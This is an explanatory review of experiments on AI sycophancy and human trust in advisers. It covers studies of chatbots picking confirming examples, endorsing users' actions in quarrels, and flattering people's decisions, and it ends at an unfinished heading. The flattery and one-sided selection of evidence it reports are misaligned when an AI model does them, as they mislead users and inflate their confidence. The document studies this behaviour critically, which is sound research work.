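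Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, separated agreement from accuracy in the laboratory. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. They answered, rated their confidence, heard a recorded adviser's opinion, and then answered again. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was correct about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

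In the first of three experiments, the advisers' answers did not depend on the participant's. People trusted the accurate advisers more, with no reliable difference between those who received feedback and those who did not. The evidence is weaker for the group without feedback alone, because the difference in its trust ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Still, agreement seems to be a reasonable guide to accuracy when an adviser is independent.

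The next experiment, with 46 people, removed that independence. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, because it often disagreed when the participant was wrong. Another was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time, because it shared most of the participant's mistakes. Participants had about a 92% chance of being right when the first adviser agreed with them, but about a 69% chance when the second did, which was slightly lower than with no adviser. A third adviser was high in both accuracy and agreement, and a fourth was low in both.

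Participants without feedback trusted the agreeable advisers more. Their ratings showed no sign that they trusted the accurate advisers more, even on the question that asked how accurate each adviser was. Accurate advisers did influence their answers more, though agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy had the largest effect on ratings, but participants still preferred the more agreeable of two equally accurate advisers.

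People without feedback may have used their own confidence to detect some of the difference in accuracy. If you are 80% sure of an answer and an adviser contradicts it, the adviser has a 20% chance of being right, compared with 50% if you were only guessing. A contradiction should therefore count more heavily against an adviser when you feel sure. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people weigh agreement this way, and that doing so lets them learn about advisers without seeing the correct answer.

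Their last experiment tested this idea with three advisers who were each right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often, but differed in which of the participant's correct answers they tended to support. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to support the answers they already felt sure of. With feedback, they rated that adviser lowest and preferred the one who tended to support correct answers they had doubted. Support is more useful to someone who is unsure, but people apparently needed feedback to notice this. The groups had about 25 people each, and some differences between pairs of advisers were not statistically reliable.

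Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran a similar test with a machine as the adviser. They asked 301 people to predict, from a profile, whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Each person made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction and gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel sure about. The model's predictions matched most people's answers on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but were right on 70% in every group. The next 10 cases were hard, and every group saw the same model predictions for them.

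Nobody learned how accurate the model had been. On the hard cases, people who had seen the most agreement followed the model more than those who had seen the least, even when it was wrong. They also considered it more accurate, competent and reliable.

In a follow-up with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had gotten either 50% or 80% of them right. After that, the stated accuracy affected how much people relied on the model, and earlier agreement had no reliable effect overall. Participants who were told 80% still rated a model as more competent if it had agreed with them more often, but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with a model that turned out to be accurate began to doubt their own ability.

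A single accuracy figure thus seems to have weakened the influence of agreement more in Lu and Yin's study than a tone after each mistake did in Pescetelli and Yeung's, where agreement kept some of its influence. The reason is uncertain because the tasks differ so much, but it may matter that Pescetelli and Yeung's participants compared four advisers, while each of Lu and Yin's saw only one model.

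In a third speed-dating experiment, people who had agreed with the model mostly on cases they felt sure about relied on it less when it disagreed with them on other cases they felt sure about. Such disagreements had no detectable effect on people who had agreed with it mostly on cases they were unsure of. The analysis covered only 308 of the 402 participants, because the groups had not agreed with their models equally often. Lu and Yin worry that people who doubt their own expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know.

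### The user's part and the aid's part

Lu and Yin fixed all of their model's predictions in advance, using answers from a pilot study, so the model never responded to the person using it. The extra reliance on models that agreed with users therefore came from how the users judged them. A company that sells an accuracy-optimised aid should also expect people to trust it more when its output happens to match their opinions.

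People may also follow an accurate aid's advice when it confirms what they believe and ignore it when it doesn't. This is called selective adherence, and it differs from misjudging the aid's overall quality. A café owner might think highly of a program that checks business plans, follow its advice on opening hours, and ignore its warning about the rent.

An experimenter could measure selective adherence by giving hopeful and doubtful people the same accurate advice and comparing how often each group follows it. Since the advice doesn't vary, any difference must come from the people. The method would not work with an aid that echoes its users, because hopeful users would never receive the unwelcome advice they might have rejected, and so would appear to follow the aid faithfully.

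It is less clear whether an aid can mislead users who don't care about being agreed with. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that it can, by choosing examples that fit what the user has said.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

In their analysis, a user sees some initial evidence, d₀, which leaves her believing each possible hypothesis h with probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot gives her a new example, d₁, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

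p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Her new belief in a hypothesis is proportional to her old belief multiplied by how well the hypothesis predicted the example. Enough examples from the real process she is trying to understand will lead her to the true hypothesis, as long as it is among those she considered. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks its examples from those that h* predicts. If she treats them as independent evidence, she will become increasingly certain of h*, whether or not it is true.

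Suppose a user has to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The true rule is "three even numbers", but she gives that a 25% chance and "even numbers going up by two" a 75% chance. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. An unbiased chatbot would probably show her a sequence like 14-2-30, which rules out the narrower rule. A sycophantic chatbot shows her 8-10-12. The narrower rule was ten times as likely to produce a sequence going up by two, so her belief in it rises from 75% to 97%, and a second such example raises it to 99.7%. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she wrongly assumes that the examples were drawn from the true rule, when the chatbot chose them to fit her guess.

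Batista and Griffiths also prove that, on average, these conversations bring users no closer to the truth. Of 1,000 users with the beliefs just described, 750 would name the narrow rule and 250 the true one. All 750 see a sequence that fits the narrow rule and become 97% sure of it. Of the 250, about 225 see a sequence that rules it out, while the other 25 happen to see one that goes up by two and also become 97% sure of the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 75%, but every user is now certain or nearly so.

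The proof assumes that a person's chance of naming a hypothesis is proportional to how likely they think it is. If all 1,000 users had instead named the hypothesis they thought most likely, all of them would have become 97% sure of the wrong rule.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people recruited online, who tried to discover this same rule with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone began with the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and between rounds the chatbot showed them another sequence. The researchers divided the participants among five versions of the chatbot.

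| Version | Sequences it showed | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the participant's rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% |
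| Default | Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the random version found the rule five times as often as those who used the default one. Between the first round and the last, average confidence in their answers fell by 56.8 points with the random version and 20.6 with the disconfirming one. It rose by 5.4 points with the default version and 9.5 with the confirming one. Most people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule, but they had learned that their first guess was probably wrong.

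The default chatbot therefore raised confidence only a little. Its main effect was to prevent the doubts that ordinary examples would have caused. It could do this just by being selective about which true examples it showed, since a sequence like 8-10-12 does obey the rule.

Batista and Griffiths expected the confirming version to lead to fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The default version did worse than the disconfirming one, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The striking contrast with random sequences came from an exploratory comparison. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group). These dropouts can't explain much of the fall in confidence, because the average drop would still have been about 48 points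 if their confidence had not changed.

It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was flattering anyone. The version instructed to praise people did no worse than the default on discovery. Batista and Griffiths offer several explanations, one of which is that GPT-5.1 may have taken a stated guess as a request for examples of it. A user who didn't realise this would be misled as badly as by flattery.

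Batista and Griffiths' task was abstract, little depended on it, and the typical participant finished in under six minutes. Participants also could not look for evidence themselves. In the original version, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, people proposed their own sequences and learned whether each one obeyed the rule. They mostly proposed sequences that fitted their current guess, so people can produce one-sided evidence without help, but they could also test sequences that didn't fit it, such as 14-2-30.

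### Allowing for a known bias

A user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would not become overconfident. She would realise that it would have shown her a sequence going up by two whichever rule was true, so her belief in the narrow rule would stay at 75%. But she still wouldn't know the rule, because the chatbot left out the counterexample.

Knowing about the half-echo would help in the same limited way. When it agreed with her, the user could lower her confidence from 90% to 78%, but she could not tell which of its answers were copies. She could get at most 75% of the questions right, compared with 80% with the independent aid. She should still give its disagreements as much weight as the independent aid's, because it disagrees only when its answer was produced independently. When either aid disagrees with her, her chance of being right falls to 37%, and she should switch to its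 answer. Someone who dismisses everything an agreeable aid says will lose these disagreements, which are its most useful answers.

The readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model are sceptical users of this kind. They know that ordinary outlets slant their reports, and they allow for the slant exactly, so it never deceives them about an outlet's quality. They still receive reports that are right 78% of the time instead of 80%, and their knowledge doesn't stop the outlets from slanting.

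Real users seldom know how biased an aid is and have to work it out as they use it. Suppose a user thinks she is equally likely to have the independent aid or the echo. Each time the aid agrees with her, the echo becomes more likely, because it always agrees and the independent aid agrees only 62% of the time. After five agreements in a row, she should be 92% sure that she has the echo, though a trusting user would take them as a sign that the aid is accurate. A sixth agreement should then raise her confidence in her own answer only from 70% to about 71%.

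One disagreement would prove to the sceptic that the aid isn't a pure echo, but it would not rule out a half-echo, which contradicts its user on 19% of questions. An aid that disagreed only about trivial matters could seem independent and still do most of the harm of an echo.

A user can better detect copying by looking at questions on which she is purely guessing. If she has an even chance of being right, an independent aid will agree with her half of the time, however accurate it is. An aid that copies her answer half of the time and otherwise answers independently will agree 75% of the time. An independent aid would agree with 15 or more of 20 such guesses only about one time in fifty, so that much agreement should make her suspicious. This test works only if she is really guessing. If she and the aid had learned the same misconception, they would agree without any copying.

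She could also look at the overall rate of agreement. An independent aid can't agree more than 70% of the time with someone who is right 70% of the time, so the half-echo's 81% should show her that it isn't independent. But she would need to know her own accuracy, and people who overrate themselves won't notice the problem. If she believed she was right 90% of the time, she would expect 81% agreement from an independent aid that was right 89% of the time.

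## Experiments on trust in flattering AI systems

A flattering chatbot can do harm if people trust it more than they should or make worse decisions after consulting it. Since 2024, researchers have tested both possibilities by giving people more and less flattering versions of an AI, with conflicting results. In some experiments, people trusted the flattering version more and became less willing to admit fault. In others, they trusted it less or made better decisions than people who had no AI.

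### Advice about a quarrel

Some of the strongest evidence that flattery raises trust comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed a user's past or planned actions. The models did so 49% more often than people, which appears to be a gap in percentage points averaged over three sets of messages. On general requests for advice, where people endorsed the action 39% of the time, the gap was 48 percentage points. On forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing deceit, lawbreaking or other harmful acts. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so newer models may score differently.

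The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the same forum. Each read either GPT-4o's reply, which took their side, or a rewritten reply that sided with the forum's readers against them. In another, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows the differences in ratings between people who got the flattering AI and people who got the unflattering one.

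| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Performance trust (belief that the AI is capable) | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust (belief that the AI has integrity) | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Making amends meant apologising, doing something to improve matters, or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. With the unflattering AI, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% with the flattering one. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

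Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label removed these effects. Half of the replies to the imagined quarrels sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, but the tone made no detectable difference to how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. In the remaining experiment, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Flattery swayed both groups about equally.

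All of these results compare a flattering AI with a disapproving one. That is reasonable for the imagined quarrels, where the disapproving reply matched the judgement of the forum's readers. For the real quarrels, nobody had established who was at fault. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. The disapproving version was therefore not an accurate adviser, and a user whose flatmate had behaved badly, for example, would have got a more accurate answer from the flattering one.

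The published differences imply that people rated their behaviour in the real quarrel at about 4.2 out of 7 after talking to the disapproving AI and about 5.2 after talking to the flattering one. Flattery accounts for the whole difference if people who had consulted nobody would have said 4.2, but for none of it if they would have said 5.2, in which case the disapproving AI made people doubt themselves. The experiment can't separate the two because every participant talked to an AI. The trust ratings have the same problem, since people may have rated the disapproving AI lower for telling them off. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

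### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited about 1,500 American adults, including some who made their decisions without AI. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how many tedious counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each, or how much tax somebody owed. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay.

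For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards giving a little or a lot. They made about a third of the decisions straight away and the rest after chatting for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot imitated ordinary products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions, plus a request to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning.

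The baseline chatbot was measurably sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points likelier to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side. If people simply followed this advice, those who leaned one way should have ended up further from those who leaned the other. Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether they did:

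change in distance = (effect of the chat on people leaning up) − (effect of the chat on people leaning down)

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards the higher choice on a task, such as giving more money, with people who leaned towards the lower one. They expressed all choices in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices on a task vary. Without a chat, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After talking to the baseline chatbot, people leaning towards the higher choice chose 0.113 lower and those leaning towards the lower choice chose 0.103 higher, so the gap shrank by about 0.22, or a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, it shrank by only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from no change.

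The extra flattery therefore cancelled most of the shift away from people's leanings, so flattery did affect participants. But the baseline chatbot's ordinary flattery was too weak to outweigh its other effects. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot was also giving people useful information. One participant who leaned towards taking on more counting jobs read that this could boost their earnings, but also that repetitive tasks often feel longer than people expect. The participant had probably already thought about the money. An argument that someone has already considered changes little, so a few opposing arguments can outweigh a larger number of supporting ones.

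The accuracy results support this explanation. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a baseline chat than with no chat. This is also the best evidence that the chatbot improved decisions, because making people's choices more similar is not an improvement in itself when a task has no correct answer, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. The better accuracy also makes it unlikely that the chats just added randomness to people's answers. Extra time to think doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the effect was no larger on tasks where people took longer.

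People also became more certain of their choices. After a baseline chat, their certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and their better accuracy justified some of that increase. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically reliable. This combination is a warning sign of over-trust, even though the experiment's main result is reassuring.

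Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed did not predict the main result, that a sycophantic chatbot drew people's choices together. The 249 experts came from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly expected the baseline chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people's choices apart, and only 10% expected it to draw them together at least as strongly as it did. Most of those who expected choices to converge wrongly thought that flattery would backfire. Only six experts predicted that the chatbot would draw choices together even though its flattery pushed them apart.

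### What the flattering AI is compared with

A sycophantic chatbot can look harmful or harmless depending on what it is compared with. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot left people about as far apart as they were with no chat, but about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the baseline chatbot did. If they had tested only the two chatbots, they would have correctly found that more flattery pushes people apart, but readers might have wrongly concluded that people were better off deciding alone.

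Experimental evidence therefore suggests that the results conflict because the comparison groups differed, at least for economic decisions. This explanation is still untested for quarrels, where people who used no AI might have been just as unwilling to apologise as those who talked to the flattering AI.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. However, Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on political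 attitudes in these experiments, and that the changes came from models with more explicit instructions to agree or disagree.

How much these results matter for ordinary users depends on how much ordinary chatbots flatter, and the measurements are hard to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering version of GPT-4o endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Their baseline chatbot was more sycophantic than about 65% of these models, and their more sycophantic chatbot exceeded all 54.

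Both findings could be right, because Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements of people's behaviour, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments about decisions such as saving and investing. A model's answers might be fairly balanced on a savings plan and still endorse a user's decision to miss his sister's wedding.

### One-sided arguments and compliments

The experimental findings are more consistent on which part of flattery changes people's minds. In Rathje and colleagues' research, the one-sided selection of facts drove the changes in attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments best predicted a chatbot's effect on choices, followed by its agreeableness and then its flattering language. Cheng and colleagues found that friendly and machine-like replies, which differed only in tone, had similar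 effects on people's judgements.

Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of the three measures suggests that selective truth does more damage than praise. Being called a visionary would probably do the man with the café little harm if the chatbot also told him about the rent. The evidence is not conclusive, because the comparison is a correlation across conversations whose features tend to occur together. Still, a company that removed the compliments but kept the one-sided arguments might leave the more harmful behavior in place.

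### Flattery that people notice

An early experiment found that flattery lowered trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half of them had standard ChatGPT and half had a version built to agree with them. Participants gave an initial answer to each question and a final one after any use of the AI, which was required for the first question and optional for the other two. With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the AI and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the agreeable version. Participants' self-rated trust rose with standard ChatGPT and fell with the agreeable version.

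Carro describes the flattery as highly exaggerated. The AI endorsed whatever date participants guessed, which was hard to miss, and many recognised that something was wrong with it. The sample also raises doubts. Carro rejected 70 participants (41%) because they had not followed the instructions or because the agreeable AI had given accurate answers instead of flattering ones.

The fall in trust ratings was statistically significant only among people who learned the correct answers, so their distrust may partly have been a reaction to discovering that the AI was wrong. Carro argues that people who did not get this feedback also distrusted the AI. Their written comments support that, but their ratings alone do not.

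In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tried to separate agreement from the compliments that make it conspicuous. In their experiment, 224 people discussed driverless cars with GPT-4o. Some versions adopted the participant's opinion and argued for it, while others kept presenting both sides. Half of each kind praised the participant and half stayed neutral. The table shows how authentic people found each version, on a scale from 1 to 7.

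| Manner | Adopted the participant's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed more authentic to participants when it came without compliments. Of those whose chatbot was complimentary and agreeable, 26 expressed scepticism in their comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". By contrast, a man whose chatbot agreed neutrally thought it did so because he was making good points. He could easily have inferred from its agreement that it was accurate, as the economists' newspaper readers do.

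The evidence about trust itself is weaker. Sun and Wang found a statistical path from the chatbot's behaviour to trust through authenticity, which is less direct than finding that one group trusted its chatbot more. Compliments also had a separate, positive link with trust, because they made the chatbot seem more like a social companion. Participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81.

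Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes to driverless cars, but if a chatbot made supporters keener and opponents more hostile, the two changes could cancel out in the average. In an exploratory analysis, 73% of people who used the neutral, agreeable chatbot kept or strengthened their initial view, compared with 57% of those who used the neutral one that presented both sides. This is only weak evidence that agreement hardened opinions, because the figures include people whose views did not change.

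It is therefore plausible that Carro's results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues because Carro's participants could notice the flattery more easily, but researchers have only partly tested this explanation. Sun and Wang's experiment comes closest to testing it, and its results for authenticity support it more clearly than its results for trust. People also seem bad at recognising flattery less crude than that in Carro's study. Cheng and colleagues' participants called the AI "objective" or "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it disapproved of them. In Rathje and colleagues' research, people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

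### Stated trust and actual reliance

The five studies also measured different things under similar names.

| Study | Flattering AI compared with | Measure of trust or liking | Measure of judgement or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving AI | Trust questionnaire | Belief of being right, willingness to make amends |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A less flattering AI and no AI | Usefulness, enjoyment, choice of chatbot | Choices, accuracy, certainty |
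| Rathje and colleagues | Chatbots that challenged the user | Preference, perceived bias | Political attitudes, self-ratings |
| Carro | Standard ChatGPT | Trust questionnaire, use of the AI | Final answers to factual questions |
| Sun and Wang | An AI that presented both sides | Trust questionnaire | Attitudes to driverless cars |

People can say they trust an AI less and still be influenced by it just as much. Cheng and colleagues tested this fairly directly by randomly attributing the same replies to an AI or a person. People trusted the replies less when they were attributed to an AI, with moral trust about one point lower on a scale from 0 to 7, but the flattery affected their judgements to the same extent whichever label they saw.

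Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the baseline, but it made them more certain of their choices. A company could not have learned which chatbot made these users overconfident by asking them which one helped more.

Carro's measure of behaviour can count people as trusting an AI that they ignored. It counts them as trusting the AI if they used it and their final answer matched its reply. When the AI agrees with whatever they first thought, people can meet the second condition by keeping their first answer. Of the participants who had the agreeable version and never learned the correct answers, 16 counted as trusting it on all three questions. Fifteen of them said that its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, so they may have been trusting their own judgement instead.

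None of these experiments fully measures over-trust. Cheng and colleagues measured trust carefully, but in the real quarrels they had no standard for judging how trustworthy either AI was. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure accuracy on seven tasks, but they asked about usefulness and certainty rather than trust. A 6% to 9% rise in a trust rating is consistent with over-trust but doesn't show how much more people would rely on the AI's bad advice.

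### Questions with and without a right answer

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether flattery is less dangerous on questions with a right answer, since facts limit what a chatbot can plausibly say. They found no significant difference between tasks with and without a correct answer, or between moral and non-moral ones, and the baseline chatbot brought people's choices closer together in every category. A right answer does not reliably protect people either, since GPT-5.1's default behaviour hindered them in Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery task, which had one.

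Whether a question has a right answer therefore explains little by itself, but the moral tasks in this comparison were fairly impersonal. Participants decided how to share small sums with strangers or how much society should spend on curing a disease. Someone who has just excluded a friend from a party has more reason to want to hear that he behaved well. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake. No experiment described here has compared personal and impersonal questions using the same chatbots and a group without AI.

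The results may also depend on who the participants were. Carro; Cheng and colleagues; Sun and Wang; and Conlon and Schwardmann all recruited members of the public through the same online platform, and none of their tasks came from a participant's own profession. An engineer who asks a chatbot to check her design knows more about her task than these participants did about theirs, but she also has more pride invested in the answer. The trial with AI-trained physicians doesn't show how flattery affects professionals, because it did not test flattery.

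### Whether people want more flattery

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the flattering AI, and those in Rathje and colleagues' study consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. If that preference had no limit, companies would have a commercial reason to keep making their models more sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people wanted more flattery than the baseline chatbot offered. After each chat, they asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, and told them that the choice might count. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic chatbot again than the baseline one, and they rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. These differences were tiny, and the first was only marginally significant. The same participants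 clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o.

People can prefer a flattering AI to one that scolds or contradicts them and still find extra flattery tiresome. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already supply about as much validation as users want. That would fit their comparison of 54 models, which found no clear upward trend in sycophancy among those released since 2024. But all 54 produced more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so the level may be stable and still high. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also shows that a company can release a model that flatters users more than they want.

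They also found that participants asked for AI help more often on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. The experiment included no personal questions, where flattery may do the most harm, so it does not show whether people ask for less help with those too. According to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI.

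### One conversation or many

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, but people may consult the same chatbot for years. Over that time, they could learn to recognize its flattery or come to depend on it.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants typically spent an hour on the experiment, and their response to the chatbot did not clearly change in that time. The baseline chatbot moved their choices closer together by 0.18 standard deviations over the first five tasks and 0.24 over the last five, a difference that was not statistically reliable. People who used AI tools at least weekly were drawn away from their initial leanings more than others were. They may have learned to allow for flattery, but frequent users may also differ from others in ways unrelated to experience.

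*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. It found that sycophantic AI provided emotional support immediately but changed how people approached their closest relationships. This is evidence that repeated use can have effects that a single conversation would not reveal. The studies did not test whether people came to trust the AI's accuracy too much.

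Such a test would need to run for weeks, with participants making decisions whose outcomes the researchers could check. Only some participants would learn the outcomes. If people judge an aid by how often it agrees with them, those who never learn the outcomes should trust a flattering aid more with each conversation. Carro's participants saw only three answers, too few to show whether trust grows this way.

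## Which safeguards work for which kind of aid

Researchers developed most remedies for over-trust using aids that had no information about their users' opinions. Several should also help with an aid that tends to please. Asking people to decide before they see the advice protects their judgement from the influence of an accurate aid, but it can backfire if a pleasing aid receives their decision.

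### Performance feedback

Telling people whether the aid was right helps with both kinds of aid, at least in the laboratory. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants gave accuracy more weight than agreement once a tone marked their mistakes, and a single accuracy figure had a similar effect in Lu and Yin's study. Lucas and colleagues note that people commonly assume a machine is perfect until they see it make an error. But a user who makes the same error as the aid won't notice it unless she learns the right answer from somewhere else.

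A record of an aid's results can also mislead, because it leaves out what matters most, which is how often the aid contradicts the user's mistakes. Over 100 questions, a user who is right 70% of the time would see the independent aid score 80 and the echo score 70, and might conclude that the echo is nearly as useful. But the independent aid contradicts 24 of her 30 mistakes, while the echo contradicts none. To discover this, she has to write down her own answers too and check who was right whenever she and the aid differed.

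People often ask chatbots for advice whose results they will learn late or never. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that researchers measure those results days or weeks afterwards. A company could also follow up, for example by asking the man a year later whether his café is still open. Whether such follow-ups would reduce over-trust is untested.

### The evidence and the aid's reasoning

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested whether people use an aid better when they can see how it reached its advice. In their experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, given the vehicles' speed, fuel use and visibility. A program recommended a vehicle each time and was right 75% of the time. The students always saw how much weight the program gave each factor, and for half of the missions they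 also saw its calculations, including which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

| | Weights only | Weights and calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

By these figures, students chose correctly on about 83% of missions when they saw only the weights, and on about 87% when they also saw the calculations. They had scored about 83% without the program in 20 practice missions, so it seems to have helped them only when they could see its calculations. Nearly all the improvement came from accepting good advice. Students still chose wrongly on more than a quarter of the missions where the advice was bad, even though they learned after every mission whether the program had been right.

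About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These labels were accurate, since the program was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% of the time when somewhat confident. Students used the labels, but this made no overall difference. When the program was highly confident, students accepted more of its correct advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64% against 74%).

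The calculations were useful because students could check them against a map, which would still show the rain if the program had left it out. A chatbot's reasons are harder to check this way. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models can give explanations that are inconsistent or do not reflect how the model reached its answer. If the man asks his chatbot why it praised his plan, it will probably write more about the busy street. One-sided arguments seem to change people's minds more than compliments do, so asking a pleasing aid for its reasons may well increase over-trust. This is an inference, because Tatasciore and colleagues' program did not respond to its users' opinions.

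Access to the raw data should help with both kinds of aid, because a figure such as a rent stays the same whatever the user hopes. American regulators used this safeguard when they required nuclear plants to show the actual position of their valves. It works only if people check the data, though, and the students in Skitka's research often followed an aid's wrong instructions with accurate gauges in front of them.

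Confidence labels are riskier with an aid built to please, because the stated confidence may also depend on the user. A briefing from Brookings, an American research institute, describes a study in which some models gave poor estimates of their own uncertainty when the user had suggested a wrong answer. Further training reduced the problem.

### Accountability and training

Making people answer for their decisions can reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation-bias errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

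Paying people for accuracy has a similar aim. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people questions on which the AI's advice was wrong by design. People with access to the AI almost never said they didn't know. They answered more questions than people without AI and were correct about a third as often, yet their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought the advice less, followed it less and were more accurate. They still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI.

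Researchers in both studies arranged the aid's errors in advance, so the results apply most directly to aids that don't respond to the user's opinion. With a pleasing aid, accountability might make people check more often but not more effectively. For example, a manager who has to defend a decision may ask her chatbot three more times whether it is sound and feel more confident each time it agrees.

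Training has a weaker record. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and the physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the suggestions they received contained errors. Letting trainees experience the aid's failures works better than describing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that engineering students who had met rare failures in training checked a diagnostic aid's advice more carefully afterwards, though not always carefully enough.

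Warnings seem no more likely to work against flattery, since people who knew a reply came from an AI were swayed as much as those who thought a person had written it. Teaching people what to tell the aid might help more, because what they tell it affects the answer they get.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

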